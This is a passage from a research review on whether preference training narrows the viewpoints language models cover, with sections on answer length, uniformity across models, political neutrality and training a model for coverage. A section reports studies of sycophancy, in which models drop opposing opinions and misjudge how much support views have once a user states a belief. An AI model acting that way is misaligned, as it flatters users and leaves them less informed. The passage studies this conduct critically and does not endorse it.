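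Length probably accounts for much of the gain in coverage, since a 412-word chat answer has far more room for two arguments than a 37-word base answer. Five base answers total about 185 words, less than half the length of one chat answer, and a reader who saw all five would often find both a yes and a no. The study therefore doesn't show that training raised coverage per word.

Answer length is a weaker explanation for the loss of variety, even though long texts on the same subject tend to share more words than short ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but overlapped more. On a second set of 50 questions from online forums, the base model's answers averaged 149 words but overlapped by only 0.11.

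GPT-3.5 Turbo's 98-word answers scored nearly as well on helpfulness as the long ones from Llama 2 Chat, so a model doesn't need 400 words to seem helpful. Lake and colleagues classified stances only for the Llama models. Classifying them for GPT-3.5 Turbo too would have helped to separate viewpoint coverage from answer length.

The label "both" can also overstate coverage. An answer about zoos that gave V1 and V3 would count as "both", although its coverage of the five viewpoints is 0.4. For this reason, Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider such yes-or-no questions unsuitable for a benchmark. Some of the questions also have settled answers. One asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and moving from "no" to "both" there is false balance.

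Llama 2 Chat had both preference training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Without any training, the example conversations moved the base model part of the way towards the chat model on every measure in the table. When the researchers also added summaries of the chat model's answers to the prompt, the closest of five base answers was almost as similar to a chat answer as two chat answers were to each other. Training seems to have made the model favor a kind of answer it could already write.

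### Variety in other studies

Other researchers have found a similar loss of variety, although most didn't measure coverage. Lake and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced diversity more than supervised fine-tuning did. Because that study separates the two stages, it better isolates the effect of preference training. Kirk's tests included summarization, where varied outputs aren't obviously desirable.

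Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only outputs good enough to use. Preference-trained models used less varied words and sentence structures than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone, but they produced more distinct good outputs in total because more of their outputs were good. In a made-up example, a base model might write 20 good answers out of 100, all different, while a preference-trained model writes 80 good answers out of 100, containing 40 different ideas. The share of good answers that are distinct falls from 100% to 50%, but the number of distinct good answers doubles.

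This result helps someone who can generate many answers and keep the best, but a person who asks once gets one answer either way. The study also used tasks that a computer could score without human help, so its "semantic diversity" isn't diversity of viewpoint.

*Artificial Hivemind* is probably the best-known evidence of uniformity. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, sampled 50 answers to each request from each model, and compared the answers' embeddings. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so asking a second chatbot may add less variety than one would hope. The main results cover only finished models, not versions from before preference training, and most of the requests were for things like slogans and stories.

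Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that 0.8 is a poor similarity threshold because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity is real. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests to show how much variety to expect.

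They also repeated the paper's best-known test, a request for a metaphor about time, on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues had reported two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The current version of their paper describes these more cautiously, as two visible regions in a plot. In the newer test, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, but the other comparisons varied and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

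Much of this variety came from 132 answers that each listed several metaphors. Five of the 15 models produced most of these answers. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all answers and 1.9 across those that gave only one, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in lists. This is the clearest sign in recent models of the shift that Lake and colleagues described, from variety across answers to variety within a single answer. It is only weak evidence about viewpoints, because listing five metaphors is much easier than explaining five sides of an argument.

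In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) asked how much of the range of human responses a model reaches when it answers many times. They counted a human response as reached if at least one model output was close to it in meaning.

| Task | Five open models, average | Another group of people |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of new uses for an object | 35% | 89% |
| Naming unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
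| Writing Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

The human and model samples were the same size, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. The gap was largest for unusual responses at the edges of the human range. If the same happens with disputed questions, repeated answers would be much more likely to omit V5 than V1. Making the models choose words more randomly raised the three averages to 50%, 55% and 53%, but more of the output then fell outside the human range. The study used small and medium-sized models from 2024 and early 2025 and had no base models for comparison, so its results don't show whether preference training caused the gap.

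Prompting can often restore lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. In the study of book reviews, Majer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as different people covered more topics than increasing its randomness did, for every model they tested. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect on political questions when they asked for ten answers in a single prompt. But people who don't know that other answers exist have no reason to ask for them, so the default answer still matters most.

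Newer models don't show better coverage in every test. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of claims rose over successive generations of most model families, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more preference training steadily reduces diversity. But Fane and Surdeanu found that none of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged that disputed Wikidata claims were disputed, and that a reasoning mode did more harm than good. Developers train reasoning largely on problems with a single right answer, which might encourage a model to settle on one answer where several are defensible. Fane and Surdeanu's benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

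### When the user states a belief

Pleasing people conflicts most directly with covering viewpoints when the model knows what the user thinks. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mundada and colleagues found that models' coverage of the opinions in Reddit threads fell systematically when the prompt revealed the user's belief. The models mainly dropped opinions that opposed it.

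This test combined several answers to each question, so the fall in diversity may differ for someone who reads only one. It also covered only threads with enough contradictory opinions. The result is still worrying because opposing opinions became harder to get, even by asking again.

Stating a belief in the prompt also made a model worse at estimating what other people think. In a follow-up test, Mundada and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of opinions from a community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and asked which opinion had received more votes. Its accuracy was 77.4% with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. Guessing would give 50%, so the belief removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over chance. This matters for any system that tries to report how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues recommend.

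Preference training could plausibly reduce the range of views each user sees, because the reward *r(x,a)* depends on the whole prompt, including anything the user has said about themselves. If people who support zoos prefer an answer that agrees with them by 60 to 40, a reward model can learn that pattern, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives supporters that answer 98% of the time. Opponents get the opposite answer. Each group then sees less of the other side's case, although the model still produces both sides across all users.

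Mundada and colleagues also blame preference training, but comparing finished models can't confirm this. Base models may also write in agreement with a stated belief, because they continue whatever text they are given. A peer reviewer of the paper suggested testing open models before and after preference training, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect could be common in ordinary use, because people can reveal a belief without stating it by asking a one-sided question. In Sharma and colleagues' study, participants asked more of these questions when using a chatbot than when using a search engine.

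### Coverage and political neutrality

A developer might try to prevent one-sided answers by training a model to be politically neutral, but neutrality and coverage are different properties. Consider three answers to the zoo question:

| Answer | Does it lean to one side? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Opinions differ, and the choice is a personal one" | No | 0 |
| V1 and V3 at equal length | No | 0.4 |
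| V1 to V5, each in proportion to its public support | Towards keeping zoos | 1.0 |

The first answer would pass a test of neutrality, but a reader would learn nothing about the debate from it. A reader would learn the most from the third answer, but might well call it slanted because 65% of its text is arguments for keeping zoos as they are.

OvertonBench reports a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality, which fits this pattern. The neutrality scores come from Model Slant, a study in which people compared pairs of answers to political questions. Of the seven models in both studies, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage but was the second most slanted on Model Slant's full leaderboard.

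With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between neutrality and coverage runs from about −0.89 to +0.50. The published rank correlation implies that the more neutral model had lower coverage in 13 of the 21 pairs and higher coverage in the other eight. The models also differ in size, style and training, any of which could affect both scores. The result is better evidence that neutrality doesn't guarantee high coverage than that neutrality reduces coverage.

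Results for Meta's Llama models are similar. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's aim that Llama 4 should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta reported that the new model showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Llama 4 Maverick's coverage was slightly lower than Llama 3.3's on both political and other questions. The differences are too small to show that the newer model is worse, but halving the rate of strong political lean didn't visibly increase coverage.

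This is unsurprising if the developer measured only lean. A model can lean less by adding missing arguments or by removing ones it used to give, and its lean score improves equally either way. A test of even-handedness needs a separate score for coverage to distinguish the two changes.

### Training a model to cover more views

Ordinary preference training may reward coverage only by accident, but a developer can reward it directly. Fu and colleagues did this with small open models. They first trained each model to imitate 16,000 example answers, each a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary. Then they used reinforcement learning on 12,000 questions. For each question, the model wrote several answers, software scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

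An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage of a reference set, 0.3 for listing perspectives that differ from one another, and 0.2 for following the format. The coverage points rise in steps and reach the maximum when an answer covers 80% of the set. The zoo answer, with V1, V2 and V3, would earn 1.2 coverage points. Adding V4 would raise this to 1.5, but also adding V5 would earn nothing more, so the reward does little to encourage including the last view, which is often the rarest.

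The reward also has no term for validity, so a developer who used it on a public system would need to add a penalty for positions that nobody holds.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, the largest model trained in the study. The first score is an entailment model's average rating, out of 100, of how strongly an answer supported the reference perspectives. The second comes from OvertonBench with the reworded judge prompt, and the third averages a judge model's ratings of helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

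| Model and prompt | Match with reference perspectives | Adjusted OvertonBench score | Quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 21.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 | 4.37 |
| Qwen3-8B after training for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 | 4.73 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 | 4.58 |

Training can clearly increase coverage. The small model overtook GPT-5.4 on questions from the dataset used for training, but not on OvertonBench, whose questions and viewpoints came from elsewhere. Part of its lead on the training dataset's questions probably comes from learning how that dataset phrases and divides perspectives. The comparison with the plain prompt also exaggerates the gain, because that prompt asked for a single paragraph, while the trained model was asked for a "structured comprehensive analysis".

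Length explains less of this gain than it might in Lake's study. When asked for several perspectives, Fu's 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 806 tokens on average before training and 349 after, yet its match with the reference perspectives rose from 21.2 to 45.6. The 349 tokens cover only the summary, not the list the model writes before it. Training did make answers longer than plain prompting did. Qwen2.5-3B's summaries averaged 327 tokens after training, compared with 162 tokens for its answers to the plain prompt.

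Rewarding variety within an answer did not substitute for rewarding coverage. Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several ratios between the two rewards and tested on questions with five reference perspectives.

| Weight on coverage to weight on distinctness | Match with reference perspectives | Share of perspectives that are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
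| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

A small reward for distinctness removed repetition without any drawback. A larger reward made the perspectives only slightly more distinct and made them match the reference set less closely, presumably because a model can generate distinct perspectives that nobody holds.

These experiments show no loss of helpfulness, since quality ratings rose after training for every model. But the test was unlikely to detect a loss, because GPT-5.4 did the rating and its instructions presented every question as a request for an analysis of a situation, where a reader would expect breadth. Fu and colleagues report that a check against human ratings supported GPT-5.4's ratings. They did not record whether users preferred the trained models' answers, or whether the models had begun to list perspectives on questions that need a single fact.

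### How to measure the trade-off

A more decisive experiment would start several training runs from the same model, with the same preference data and the same β, and vary only the weight λ on coverage:

$$R = r_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \times \text{coverage}$$

The models from every run would have to write answers of about the same length, say 225 to 275 words, so that a model could add a viewpoint only by giving the others less space. The reference sets used for scoring should come from a different source than those used in training, and the evaluator should also score validity to catch invented positions.

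People would then choose between an answer from each run and one from the run with λ at 0, without knowing which was which. If they chose the broader answers at least half the time, helpfulness and coverage would not conflict at that length. The sample should include supporters of every viewpoint in known proportions, because an overall average could hide a majority that dislikes reading the other side.

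The experiment would need to detect small preferences, since training amplifies them. If raters favored the narrower of two equally likely answers by just 55 to 45, a model trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 would give the narrower one 88% of the time. Reliably detecting a preference of that size takes about 780 independent comparisons for each value of λ, and more if many comparisons use the same question.

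A developer could also use the result to work out how large λ needs to be. A 55-to-45 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20 in reward. If the broader answer has a coverage of 1.0 and the narrower one 0.4, a λ of about 0.33 cancels the gap, and anything higher makes the broader answer more likely. For a 60-to-40 preference, the λ that cancels the gap is 0.68.

When people choose between two answers, the broader one shows them what the narrower one left out. A chatbot user, however, sees only one answer and may be satisfied with it because they don't know what is missing. A second group should therefore rate one answer each. In both groups, half the prompts should state a belief, to measure how much sycophancy reduces coverage at each value of λ. Some questions should have settled answers, to check whether rewarding coverage has taught the model to present facts as open disputes.
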